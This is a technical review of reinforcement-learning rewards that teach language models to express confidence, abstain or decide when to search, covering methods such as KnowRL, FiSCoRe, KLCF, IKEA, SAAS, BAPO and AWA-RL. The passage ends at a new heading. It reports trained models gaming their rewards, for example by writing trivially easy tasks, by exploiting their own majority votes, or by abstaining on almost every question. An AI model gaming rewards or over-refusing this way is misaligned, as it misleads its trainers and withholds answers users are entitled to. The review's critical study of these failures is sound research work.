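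PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, also provides a confidence estimate that the model doesn't have to write out. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The critic's prediction at the end of a reply estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME, this estimate had the lowest calibration error of any method, 0.06, with an AUC of 0.88. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was 0.67, worse than that of the written reports.

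Models can also report confidence in parts of a long answer, where a single "I don't know" would discard useful parts along with the doubtful ones. Wu and colleagues had the model give a confidence for each step of a maths solution, but based the reward only on whether the final answer was right. They used the lowest step confidence as the confidence of the whole solution, which encourages the model to mark its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, the chance that a correct step had a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.62 to 0.79. A program could then highlight the doubtful steps and keep the rest of the solution.

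## KnowRL: rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

All the rewards described so far need an answer key, because they depend on whether the model's answers are right. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) replaces the key with a measure of how well the model agrees with itself. This allows training on subjects for which nobody has prepared questions and answers. The risk is that a model can agree with itself and still be wrong.

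Ren, Qiao and colleagues' *KnowRL* (2025) describes an unrelated method with the same name. Unlike Kale and Dhami's method, it builds factual checks into the training of models that reason before answering. The paper reports a 20.3% drop in wrong answers on SimpleQA for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### How the reward works

Each round begins with the model writing 50 to 60 tasks that it considers feasible for itself. In a separate run, it does the same for infeasible tasks. The prompt includes three examples, which initially come from a set of 100 that the untrained model wrote and people checked. Later rounds also draw examples from tasks on which the model's judgements agreed. At round 25, Llama-3.1-8B's feasible tasks included translating "The cat sat on the mat" into French, and its infeasible ones included giving the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction with irrefutable evidence.

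The model then judges each task eight times, replying "feasible" or "infeasible". The reward is the share of judgements that match the majority:

r = (number of judgements in the majority) / 8.

If six judgements are "feasible" and two are "infeasible", the reward is 6/8, or 0.75. Eight identical judgements give a reward of 1, and an even split gives 0.5, the lowest possible. Judging by coin toss would give 0.64 on average.

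A 6-to-2 split in the judgements earns a reward of 0.75 whichever label is in the majority, even if the model wrote the task as an example of the opposite kind. As Kale and Dhami describe the update, the reward goes to the task, so the six majority judgements don't score higher than the other two. Training therefore directly favours writing tasks on which the judgements agree. The judgements change only because they come from the same weights.

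The published settings raise another doubt because they list a temperature of 0 for the judgements. At that temperature, eight replies to the same prompt would be almost identical, so nearly every task would earn a reward of 1. Either the listed temperature is a mistake or the reward carried very little information.

### Results after 30 rounds

Kale and Dhami trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them in two ways. One is a self-consistency test that follows a procedure from *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025). The model writes feasible and infeasible tasks, then receives them back as requests. It scores a point if it attempts a task it wrote as feasible, or if it declines a task it wrote as infeasible and gives the same reason, from a list of eleven, as when it wrote the task.

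The other test uses SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* The dataset mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that three analysts agreed nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Kale and Dhami used 500 of each. The F1 score combines the share of the model's flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of all unanswerable questions that it flags.

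| Test and model | Before | After 30 rounds | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency accuracy, Llama | 33.56 | 42.99 | 9.4 | 28% |
| Self-consistency accuracy, Qwen | 39.22 | 48.29 | 9.1 | 23% |
| SelfAware F1, Llama | 56.12 | 63.10 | 7.0 | 12% |
| SelfAware F1, Qwen | 62.17 | 68.29 | 6.1 | 10% |

The paper's headline gains of 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1 are relative, and equal about 9 and 7 percentage points. Most of the self-consistency gain came in the first ten rounds, and Llama's scores had stopped rising by round 30.

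Both trained models still score low on the self-consistency test, below the 50% that a model would get by attempting every task. That baseline follows from the scoring formula, because half of the tasks were ones the model had written as feasible. In Kale and Nadadur's own tests with the same prompts, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had scored 70%.

The SelfAware gains are also hard to interpret, because F1 can rise without the model getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Llama scored 56 before training and 63 after. A program that flagged questions at random would get the same scores by flagging 64% and 86% of them, respectively. Kale and Dhami give only the combined F1, so the gain could reflect better judgement or just more flagging.

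The KnowRL researchers compared each trained model only with its untrained version. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved reasoning as much as correct ones. A control run with random rewards would have shown how much of KnowRL's gain came from rewarding agreement.

### How the models exploited the reward

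In spot checks during training, Kale and Dhami found that the models had begun to write overly simple or overly complex tasks, using keywords and phrasings that made agreement more likely. This is an easy way to earn a high reward, because eight judgements on whether the model can add two and two, or produce a video, will match even if it judges its abilities poorly on less obvious tasks.

In response, they added three filters that discard a task if:

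- its wording overlaps too much with that of an existing task;
- it contains keywords such as "image", "video" or "training models", which make it obviously infeasible for a text-only model;
- the untrained model assigns its text a very low probability, which usually means that the wording is garbled.

The filters block some easy ways for the model to agree with itself, but the reward still favours easy agreement. A simple, fluent task on a new subject passes all three filters. The cat-on-the-mat translation from round 25 is very easy. None of the filters checks whether the model judges a task correctly.

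### Which test could detect a consistent mistake?

KnowRL assumes that a model with stable judgements about its abilities understands those abilities well, but a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a small model cannot reliably multiply two twelve-digit numbers without a tool. It receives the full reward of 1 if it judges the task feasible all eight times, but only 0.75 if it judges the task infeasible two of those times, although its judgements are then closer to the truth.

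The self-consistency test cannot detect this mistake, because it compares the model's earlier label with its later behaviour without grading the answer. A model that wrote the multiplication as a feasible task, attempted it and got it wrong would still score a point. Kale and Nadadur used the test to measure how often models contradicted themselves, which could be more or less often than they were wrong. Kale and Dhami nevertheless cite the results as evidence that the best models "misjudge their own competence" more than a fifth of the time.

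SelfAware can detect some consistent mistakes, such as always treating a philosophical riddle as a factual question, because its labels come from people. However, like other sets of unanswerable questions, SelfAware barely tests what a particular model knows. Yin and colleagues assumed that models would know the answers to the ordinary questions because Wikipedia contains them, but GPT-4 got only 42.64% right. The test marks a model wrong for correctly recognising that it doesn't know one of those answers.

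So neither test could reveal that a model consistently overestimates what it can do. A direct test would be to grade the trained model's attempts at the tasks it calls feasible. People did this for the 50 feasible examples in the starting set, before any training.

Using larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in all 15 random samples. They tested nine Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, these consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while other errors became much rarer. The study covers factual answers, and the results may differ for judgements of feasibility.

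A second model can help, because different models tend to make different consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues added a reading of another model's hidden states to a probe for wrong answers, which raised the AUC on consistent errors in every comparison. Rewarding agreement with a second model might similarly avoid some of the mistakes that KnowRL reinforces.

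### Majority votes as rewards in mathematics

There is more evidence about agreement rewards in mathematics, where trainers without an answer key can treat the most common answer in a group as correct and reward every reply that gives it. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. KnowRL's 30 rounds covered a few thousand tasks at most, which may have been too few to show a collapse.

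*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME problems with majority votes instead of an answer key, the share of replies giving the most common answer rose much faster, but accuracy did not rise to match. Agreement may be a reasonable sign of knowledge in an untrained model, but it becomes a worse one when training rewards it directly.

*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that a model can maximise agreement by putting the same common symbol in the answer box each time. GRPO also makes a wrong majority hard to overturn. If seven of eight replies agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of only +0.38, while the eighth gets −2.65, even if it is the only correct one.

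Majority voting can still work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether the errors in the votes are related across a batch of questions. Unrelated errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, but shared errors add up. Rahman and colleagues found that rewards based on a model's own outputs worked for Qwen models in maths and science, where their pretraining was strong. Such rewards failed for Llama models, and for Qwen on unfamiliar graph puzzles.

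Voting seems poorly suited to self-assessment, because overconfidence is a shared error. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) found that memorisation led every model tested to overestimate its reasoning ability in science and mathematics. If a model errs in the same direction on most tasks, voting will not cancel out its mistakes.

### FiSCoRe: keeping the answers that most samples share

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, also reward agreement, but they apply it to answers and add an answer key. Their method, FiSCoRe, samples ten replies to each question. Every reply contains an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. A small language model groups the answers by meaning. A reply then earns a confidence reward of 1 in two cases:

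- It contains "sure", and its answer belongs to a group of at least five.
- It contains "unsure", and its answer belongs to a group of fewer than five.

Suppose the question is which mythical beings lived on Mount Etna, and seven replies name the Cyclopes while three name the nymphs. Each of the seven earns the reward if it contains "sure", and each of the three if it contains "unsure". FiSCoRe scores each reply separately, whereas KnowRL gives one score for all eight judgements. The cut-off is flawed because, if five replies name the Cyclopes and five name the nymphs, all ten earn the reward for "sure" even though half of them are wrong.

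An and Xu added a second reward, with four times the weight, for answers that match the answer key, to stop the model from giving the same wrong answer in every reply. When they removed it, the model instead learned to earn rewards by adding "unsure" to wrong answers that few other replies shared, and it ended up abstaining on almost every question.

The answer key affects the model's confidence only indirectly, by making right answers more common, so that large groups of matching replies are more likely to be right. A right answer earns the second reward whether the reply contains "sure" or "unsure", and if most replies share a wrong answer, "sure" still earns more than "unsure". An and Xu also left out training questions on which the untrained model's answers varied little, which would have removed many of its consistent mistakes.

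They trained on ParaRel and used three other test sets, including SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Their reliability score combines how well a model keeps answering questions it got right before training with how well it declines those it got wrong. The table gives this score, then the percentage of right answers. The comparison methods are R-Tuning in its "I don't know" form and a version of GRPO that uses labels based on semantic entropy.

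| Model and method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | – / 48.8 | – / 68.4 | – / 37.1 | – / 65.3 |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 79.0 / 40.5 | 49.5 / 26.3 | 43.5 / 10.8 | 39.5 / 14.6 |
| Llama, GRPO with entropy labels | 73.9 / 35.1 | 65.0 / 47.3 | 49.5 / 13.0 | 57.0 / 46.4 |
| Llama, FiSCoRe | 74.3 / 59.4 | 70.8 / 61.7 | 61.3 / 21.7 | 62.3 / 52.4 |
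| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | – / 44.1 | – / 51.7 | – / 27.6 | – / 68.8 |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 82.7 / 31.8 | 54.4 / 15.1 | 38.7 / 4.5 | 48.3 / 19.9 |
| Qwen, GRPO with entropy labels | 79.0 / 31.7 | 72.0 / 41.6 | 55.3 / 14.2 | 61.0 / 57.3 |
| Qwen, FiSCoRe | 76.6 / 51.9 | 81.1 / 51.3 | 66.8 / 20.4 | 64.6 / 58.0 |

R-Tuning did best on ParaRel, but FiSCoRe did best on all three unfamiliar datasets and kept far more correct answers. It still lost some, and Llama's share of correct answers on NaturalQuestions fell by 15 percentage points.

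Boundary drift can distort a test as well as a reward. The reliability score labels questions as known or unknown based on the model's answers before training, so it has no category for a question that the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards. On ParaRel, Llama's share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least 10.6% of the questions are of this kind.

### KLCF: rewarding long answers claim by claim

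A single "sure" or "unsure" doesn't suit a long answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward a model for including what it knew before training and leaving out the rest. They work at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, and call their method KLCF. Most of the work happens before training:

1. Sample eight long answers to each question from the base model, and split them into separate claims.
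2. Look up each claim in a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and have a language model label it supported, refuted or undecided.
3. Turn the more important supported claims into a checklist. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the lists averaged 11 items.
4. Use the supported and refuted claims to train a second model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking it up.

During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist and counts the items that the answer states correctly (C), contradicts (X) or omits (M). Three rewards follow:

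- recall = C / (C + X + M)
- precision = C / (C + X)
- truthfulness = the average score that the second model gives to all the claims in the answer

The best-performing version gave truthfulness a weight of 1/2 and recall and precision 1/4 each. Suppose an answer states six of 11 items correctly, contradicts two and omits three, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.8. Its recall is 6/11 (0.55) and its precision is 6/8 (0.75), so its total is about 0.72. An answer that makes no claims scores 0 on all three. Smaller rewards cover readability, format and length.

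Li and colleagues describe these signals as coming entirely from the base model's internal knowledge, but which claims count depends on a check against Wikipedia. This check gives KLCF a protection that KnowRL lacks. If the base model repeats a falsehood in all eight answers and Wikipedia contradicts it, the claim is left off the checklist and used to train the second model to give similar claims low scores.

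The next table shows what each part contributed to the 14-billion-parameter model's results on LongWiki, a test with long answers about Wikipedia topics. Precision here is the share of claims that the test's reference documents support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%.

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
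| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| All three | 55.2% | 68.1% |

When truthfulness was the only factual reward, the model made far fewer supported claims, the long-answer equivalent of over-refusal. On another test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to the base model's only 15% of the time, compared with 66% for the full method. The checklist rewards kept the model informative but did not make it more accurate.

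The same paper compares KLCF with Intuitor, which rewards a model for its own confidence and uses no outside information. Starting from a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, Intuitor raised precision on LongWiki from 53.2% to 58.0% and left recall almost unchanged at about 50%. From the same starting point, KLCF reached 59.7% precision and 66.3% recall. Rewarding the model's own confidence thus achieved most of KLCF's gain in precision but almost none of its gain in recall.

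Checking facts in advance also saves time. Computing KLCF's rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that looks up every claim during training. The preparation took about 20 hours, and trainers can reuse the results.

The checklist is estimated offline and can go out of date, but this does less damage than outdated labels can in TruthRL. If training helps the model remember a true fact that was missing from all eight original answers, the fact earns nothing for recall but can still earn a high truthfulness score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and that using it as the standard could reinforce the model's mistakes. They rely on the Wikipedia check to limit this. The check is weakest on subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly, because claims it can't decide are left out of both the checklist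 and the second model's training data.

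## Search agents: rewards for knowing when to look something up

KLCF checks claims against Wikipedia before training starts, and the model never reads the articles. A search agent, by contrast, is a language model that can itself query a search engine, read the passages it returns, and then search again or answer. It may still be able to answer a question outside its parametric knowledge, so "unknown" no longer means that it should abstain. It can answer from memory, search first, or abstain, either immediately or after a search that finds nothing useful.

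*SearchHorizonBench* (2026) defines the value of searching further as

Δ = p_S − p_T,

where p_S is the agent's chance of being right if it may search again, and p_T is its chance if it must answer with what it already has. The value therefore depends on the search engine as well as on the model's memory.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, abstaining earns 0 and each search subtracts 0.1. A useful page gives the agent a 95% chance of being right, and a useless one leaves its chance unchanged. The table shows the average reward for answering from memory and for searching first, with the option to abstain afterwards.

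| Chance of being right from memory | Chance that a search finds a useful page | Answer from memory | Search first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | +0.90 | +0.80 | Answer |
| 70% | 60% | +0.40 | +0.60 | Search |
| 10% | 60% | −0.80 | +0.44 | Search, then abstain if the page is useless |
| 70% | 5% | +0.40 | +0.33 | Answer |
| 10% | 5% | −0.80 | −0.06 | Abstain at once |

The agent in the second row should search even though it would usually be right without it, while the agent in the last row should not search even though it knows very little.

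### IKEA: a bonus that shrinks with each search

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called IKEA in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*. If n is the number of searches, up to a maximum of three, the reward is:

- 1 + 0.6 × (1 − n/3) for a right answer;
- 0.05 for a wrong answer after at least one search;
- 0 for a wrong answer without a search;
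- −1 for a reply in the wrong format.

Suppose the question is where the composer of *Turandot* was born. In one trajectory (a complete run from question to answer), the model recalls Puccini and answers Lucca without searching, which earns a reward of 1.6. In a second, it searches for the composer, then for his birthplace, and also answers Lucca, which earns 1.2. In a third, it searches once, finds a page about the opera's premiere and answers Milan, which earns 0.05. If these three formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +0.99, +0.38 and −1.37, so GRPO would reinforce both right answers. If the third trajectory had also answered Lucca after its one search, the advantages would be +1.22, −1.22 and 0, and GRPO would discourage the trajectory with two searches.

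Let p be the model's chance of being right from memory and s its chance of being right after one search. Answering from memory earns 1.6p on average, and searching once earns 1.4s + 0.05(1 − s). If s is 60%, searching earns more when p is below about 54%. If searching doesn't improve the model's chances, it still earns more when p is below 20%, because a wrong answer after a search earns 0.05.

The reward that Huang and colleagues call "knowledge-boundary aware" applies the same penalty per search to every question, whether or not the model knows the answer. An estimate of what the model knows enters only through the training data, which are half "easy" questions and half "hard" ones. A question is easy if at least one of several sampled answers, given without searching, is right. The reward also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so it doesn't encourage abstention.

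They trained Qwen2.5 models on NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and two not used in training, PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Search-R1, an earlier method, rewards only right answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers, then the average number of searches per question.

| Model and method | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained, no search | 48.4 / 0 | 4.9 / 0 | 26.7 / 0 |
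| 3B, trained without search | 61.4 / 0 | 6.9 / 0 | 34.2 / 0 |
| 3B, Search-R1 | 64.1 / 1.60 | 27.7 / 1.68 | 45.9 / 1.64 |
| 3B, IKEA | 70.4 / 1.05 | 26.5 / 1.10 | 48.4 / 1.07 |
| 7B, untrained, no search | 52.3 / 0 | 5.4 / 0 | 28.9 / 0 |
| 7B, trained without search | 64.2 / 0 | 9.8 / 0 | 37.0 / 0 |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 61.8 / 1.81 | 28.2 / 1.89 | 45.0 / 1.85 |
| 7B, IKEA | 70.3 / 0.67 | 29.8 / 1.14 | 50.1 / 0.91 |

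IKEA cut searches by 35% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger one, and both became more accurate. Most of the gain over Search-R1 came from easy questions, which suggests that unneeded searches can make answers worse as well as waste time. On the easy questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 7B model trained with Search-R1 got 35% right, while the untrained model got 52% right without searching.

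Only the instruction-tuned 7B model learned to search selectively, though. The 3B model learned to search less but learned very little about when to search, since it searched about once per question whether the question was easy or hard. A 7B model trained from the base version, without instruction tuning, did the same.

Experiments with the 3B model suggest that the 0.05 payment is partly responsible.

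| Reward | Right answers | Searches, easy | Searches, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 48.4% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Without the 0.05 payment | about 45.8% | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Right answers only | 48.6% | 1.77 | 1.94 |

(The paper prints 43.17% for the second row, but that average includes a score of 0.21% that is almost certainly a misprint for about 21%.)

Huang and colleagues kept the reward for searching small so that it would not cause excessive searching. But in a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of the reward's size, as it did with TruthRL's labels. Removing the reward made the model much more selective about searching, but it also lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the easy questions, many of which the model did not really know. The untrained model got only 48% of them right, because a single lucky answer was enough for a question to be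 labelled "easy".

### SAAS: comparing runs with and without search

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate of the model's knowledge boundary in the reward. For each training question, the current model produces one group of replies with search disabled and another with search enabled. The two groups determine which searches the reward penalises.

| Result | Label | Deduction from a right answer |
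|---|---|---|
| At least two right without search | No search needed | α for every search |
| None right without search, at least one right with it | Search needed | α for every search beyond the fewest used in any right reply |
| Anything else | Undetermined | None |

If the correct replies to a question in the second category used two, two and four searches, only the last loses points, by 2α. Wrong answers incur no deduction, so a model can't raise its score by skipping a search and guessing wrongly. However, the correct reply with the fewest searches may be a lucky guess, in which case the reward penalises other replies for searches that were needed.

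Like KARL, SAAS re-estimates the boundary from the current model's replies. Its estimate has an advantage over KARL's because it uses replies generated with search disabled, which measure memory directly. If the model starts searching habitually, its success rate in that group need not fall, so the habit cannot make the question look unknown. However, SAAS requires a second group of replies for each question.

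Tang and colleagues first trained an agent with a reward only for correct answers. By step 50, it searched on nearly every question, and by the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. A fixed penalty per search reduced searching but made the agent less accurate, and training collapsed around step 250. SAAS therefore rewards only accuracy at first and adds the deductions once the validation score stops improving.

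On seven sets of questions, the 3B Qwen2.5 model trained with SAAS got 45.8% right with 1.13 searches per question. Search-R1 got 41.2% with 1.47 searches, and HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps, got 43.6% with 1.89. The 7B SAAS model got 48.7% right with 0.97 searches, while HiPRAG got 49.8% with more than twice as many. But on NaturalQuestions, SAAS was 8 to 9 points less accurate than HiPRAG at both sizes.

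The 7B model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1. SAAS did better at stopping, with the share of redundant searches falling from 18.9% to 6.3%.

The same paper contains evidence of boundary drift. Between steps 100 and 300 of training, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. About half of the questions it could answer at step 300 would have been labelled unknown at step 100.

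When Tang and colleagues labelled the questions only once, using the untrained 3B model, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. They take this as proof that the knowledge boundary must be updated as the model changes, but the search counts don't fit that explanation well. An untrained model knows less, so its labels should mark fewer searches as unnecessary and lead to more searching. Instead, searches fell slightly, from 1.13 to 1.07 per question. Accuracy also fell by 2 to 3 points when they required one, three or four right answers for "no search needed" instead of two, so the 3-point drop may reflect how sensitive the training is to any change.

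### Abstaining after a failed search

IKEA's larger model got only 30% of hard questions right, and its reward did not encourage it to admit that a search had failed. BAPO gives a reward of 0.5 for that admission when none of the eight replies to a question is right.

In the first stage of BAPO's training, the reward for abstaining applies only when fewer than 5% of replies are abstentions. The second stage begins when the validation score has not improved for five steps. The reward then applies to a question only if its eight replies contain fewer than four different answers, since varied answers suggest that the model is still exploring. If a group contains neither a right answer nor an abstention, the trainer samples it again, up to twice.

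Liu and colleagues report that BAPO improved the 7B model's precision by 11.8% over ordinary GRPO and reduced its accuracy by 2.2%, both in relative terms. Averaged over four test sets, right answers fell from 51.7% to 50.5% and wrong ones from 48.4% to about 36%, while the model abstained on about 14% of questions. It avoided roughly eleven wrong answers for each right answer lost, which is a very favourable trade.

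They also checked whether the model trained with ordinary GRPO could answer the questions that BAPO declined. It failed all five attempts on about 77% of them. If BAPO had abstained at random, the figure would have been at most about 48%, GRPO's error rate on a single attempt. So BAPO tended to decline questions that were hard for the model, though up to a quarter were ones that a similarly trained model could sometimes answer. Some abstentions may also reflect weak search, since the agent could search only three times, in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and irrelevant passages can themselves cause over-refusal.

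When Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 0.5 for every abstention, regardless of the other replies, a 3B model declined 53% of questions and its accuracy fell to 31%. Under that reward, the model gains from answering only when its chance of being correct is above 50%, and the same model trained with ordinary GRPO reached only 45% accuracy.

AWA-RL sets the payment for abstaining separately for each question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, give a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Before the main training, they measure how often a search agent that never abstains gets each question right. If this share is p, with a minimum of 5%, the basic payment for abstaining is

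1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less rewarding.

| Success rate before training, p | Payment, γ = 1 | Payment, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

This reward is also the success rate above which the model should answer that question. If the success rate is still accurate, a model trained with γ = 1 should answer when it is right more than 50% of the time, and one trained with γ = 0.2 when it is right more than about 25%.

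A low γ also limits the damage from boundary drift. Suppose a question has a measured success rate of 5%, but training raises the true rate to 90%. With γ = 1, abstaining still earns 0.95 and answering earns only 0.90 on average, so the reward trains the model to decline a question it nearly always gets right. With γ = 0.2, answering earns more once the true rate passes 45%.

A second part of the reward compares the share of abstentions in each training batch with the share expected from the original success rates. If the expected share is 20% and the actual share is 60%, a base reward of 0.45 for abstaining drops to −0.28, which is below the reward for a wrong answer. This can stop the model from learning to abstain on nearly everything, but the expected share doesn't update as the model's success rates change. The correction therefore pushes a model that has improved back towards its former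 rate of abstention.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. In some runs, they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table gives average percentages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Training and payment for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only, fixed at 0 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 |
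| Reinforcement learning only, fixed at 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuned first, fixed at 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned first, fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuned first, fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| Fine-tuned first, fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned first, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
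| Fine-tuned first, AWA-RL with γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

A reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made the model that had not been fine-tuned stop answering. In principle, that reward should discourage answering only when the chance of being right is below 5%. But normalisation again cancels the size of the reward in groups with no right answer, and a model that has not yet learned to search will produce many such groups. AWA-RL avoided this collapse, probably because its batch correction can make the reward for abstaining negative.

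For the fine-tuned model, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 made about as many errors as a fixed reward of 0.2 and gave 4 points more right answers. With γ = 1, it did no better than a fixed reward. Its results were almost exactly between those for fixed rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, as expected from a method with a 50% threshold. Separate estimates for each question therefore seem to add little by themselves. The gain at γ = 0.2 may come from the batch correction, or from the lower reward on questions the model usually gets right.

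The headline gain is also smaller than it may appear. Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and precision into an F1 score, which rose from 55.6 to 58.5. They report this as 2.9% in one place and 5.2% in another because the first figure is the difference in points and the second is the relative increase.

KbPO, which Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Trust Within?*, rewards the way the agent reaches its answer. It estimates how often the model answers correctly without searching, by sampling answers with the model's weights frozen, and it uses another language model to judge the quality of the passages the agent retrieves. It prescribes a behaviour for each of the four combinations of high or low accuracy and high or low passage quality.

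| | Useful passages | Poor passages |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reliable | Combine both | Trust memory |
| Memory unreliable | Rely on the passages | Abstain |

A judge reads the agent's summary of its reasoning and decides which of the four behaviours the agent followed. The agent earns +α if it followed the prescribed behaviour and −α otherwise, in addition to a reward for a correct answer. KbPO can discourage a correct guess that rests on neither memory nor evidence, which the other rewards in this section mostly cannot. As with TruthRL, the estimate of what the model remembers is made offline and can go out of date.

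The second estimate raises a different problem, because the quality of the passages depends on the agent's own queries. An agent that writes a careless query on an unfamiliar question gets poor passages and can then earn +α by abstaining. A separate reward for useful retrieval discourages this, as does the reward for a right answer.

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapted version of KbPO with other methods in new runs. On NaturalQuestions, KbPO reached 43.1% accuracy with a 3B model and 49.0% with a 7B model, using about 2.1 searches per question at both sizes. Search-R1, with an added bonus for correct answers without searching, reached 35.2% and 41.7%, using more than three searches per question. The comparison did not measure how well KbPO abstains.

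### Search-G1: refitting the estimates during training

Search-G1 estimates the boundary with probes of the model's hidden states. One probe reads the state at the end of the question and estimates b, the chance that the model could answer without searching. A second reads the state at the end of the answer and estimates d, the chance that the answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved passages. The rewards are:

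- 1 + 0.5b for a right answer without a search;
- 1 + 0.6d(1 − b) for a right answer after a search, minus 0.02 if there was more than one;
- 0.05 for a wrong answer, and −0.1 for an invalid reply.

The next table gives the reward for three kinds of correct answer, with d set to 0.9 when the answer depends on the passages and 0.1 when it doesn't.

| Right answer | b = 0.9 (probably known) | b = 0.1 (probably unknown) |
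|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| One search, answer depends on the passages | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| One search, answer does not depend on them | 1.01 | 1.05 |

IKEA gives its largest reward to any right answer produced without a search, including a lucky guess. Search-G1 gives such a guess very little extra reward if the probe estimates that the model doesn't know the answer. Search-G1 still doesn't reward abstaining.

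A probe can go out of date because the model learns or forgets facts, which is boundary drift, or because the model starts to represent the same knowledge differently in its hidden states, so that the probe's old weights no longer detect it. Cheng and colleagues therefore refit both probes every 25 training updates. They give the current model 300 held-out questions, record which ones it answers without searching and which answers change when they delete the passages, and train new probes on the results. This adds at most 1,800 replies to the 16,000 that the model produces between refits, or about 11%.

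They also tested what happens without refitting. The table gives the AUC of each probe after 150 updates, on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Probe | 3B, never refitted | 3B, refitted | 7B, never refitted | 7B, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model answer without searching? | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Does the answer depend on the passages? | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Without refitting, the probe for the knowledge boundary ended up no better than chance. Boundary drift alone is unlikely to explain this, because a model that gains some facts during training should still know most of what it knew before. A change in the hidden states is a more plausible main cause, but each refit updates the labels, the hidden states and the probe together, so the test can't separate the two causes.

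The effect on the agent was much smaller than on the probes. Without refitting, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 36.8% to 35.7% for the 3B model and from 47.5% to 46.6% for the 7B model, and both models made about 14% more searches. With four training runs per method, accuracy differences of about one point could be due to chance. A score for how well answers follow the evidence fell more clearly, from about 0.97 to 0.91 for the 3B model.

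The effect is small partly because the reward depends mainly on whether the answer is right, and partly because the probes worked early in training, when the model was forming its habits. Removing the estimate of b from the reward lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so even an outdated estimate seems to have been better than none. Refitting more often did not always help, since updating every 10 steps gave worse overall results than updating every 25.

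Search-G1 was the most accurate method on NaturalQuestions, scoring 45.3% with the 3B model and 51.2% with the 7B model. Its lead over the best competing method was within the range of chance, but its lead over Search-R1 was not.

### Search counts are a poor measure of knowledge

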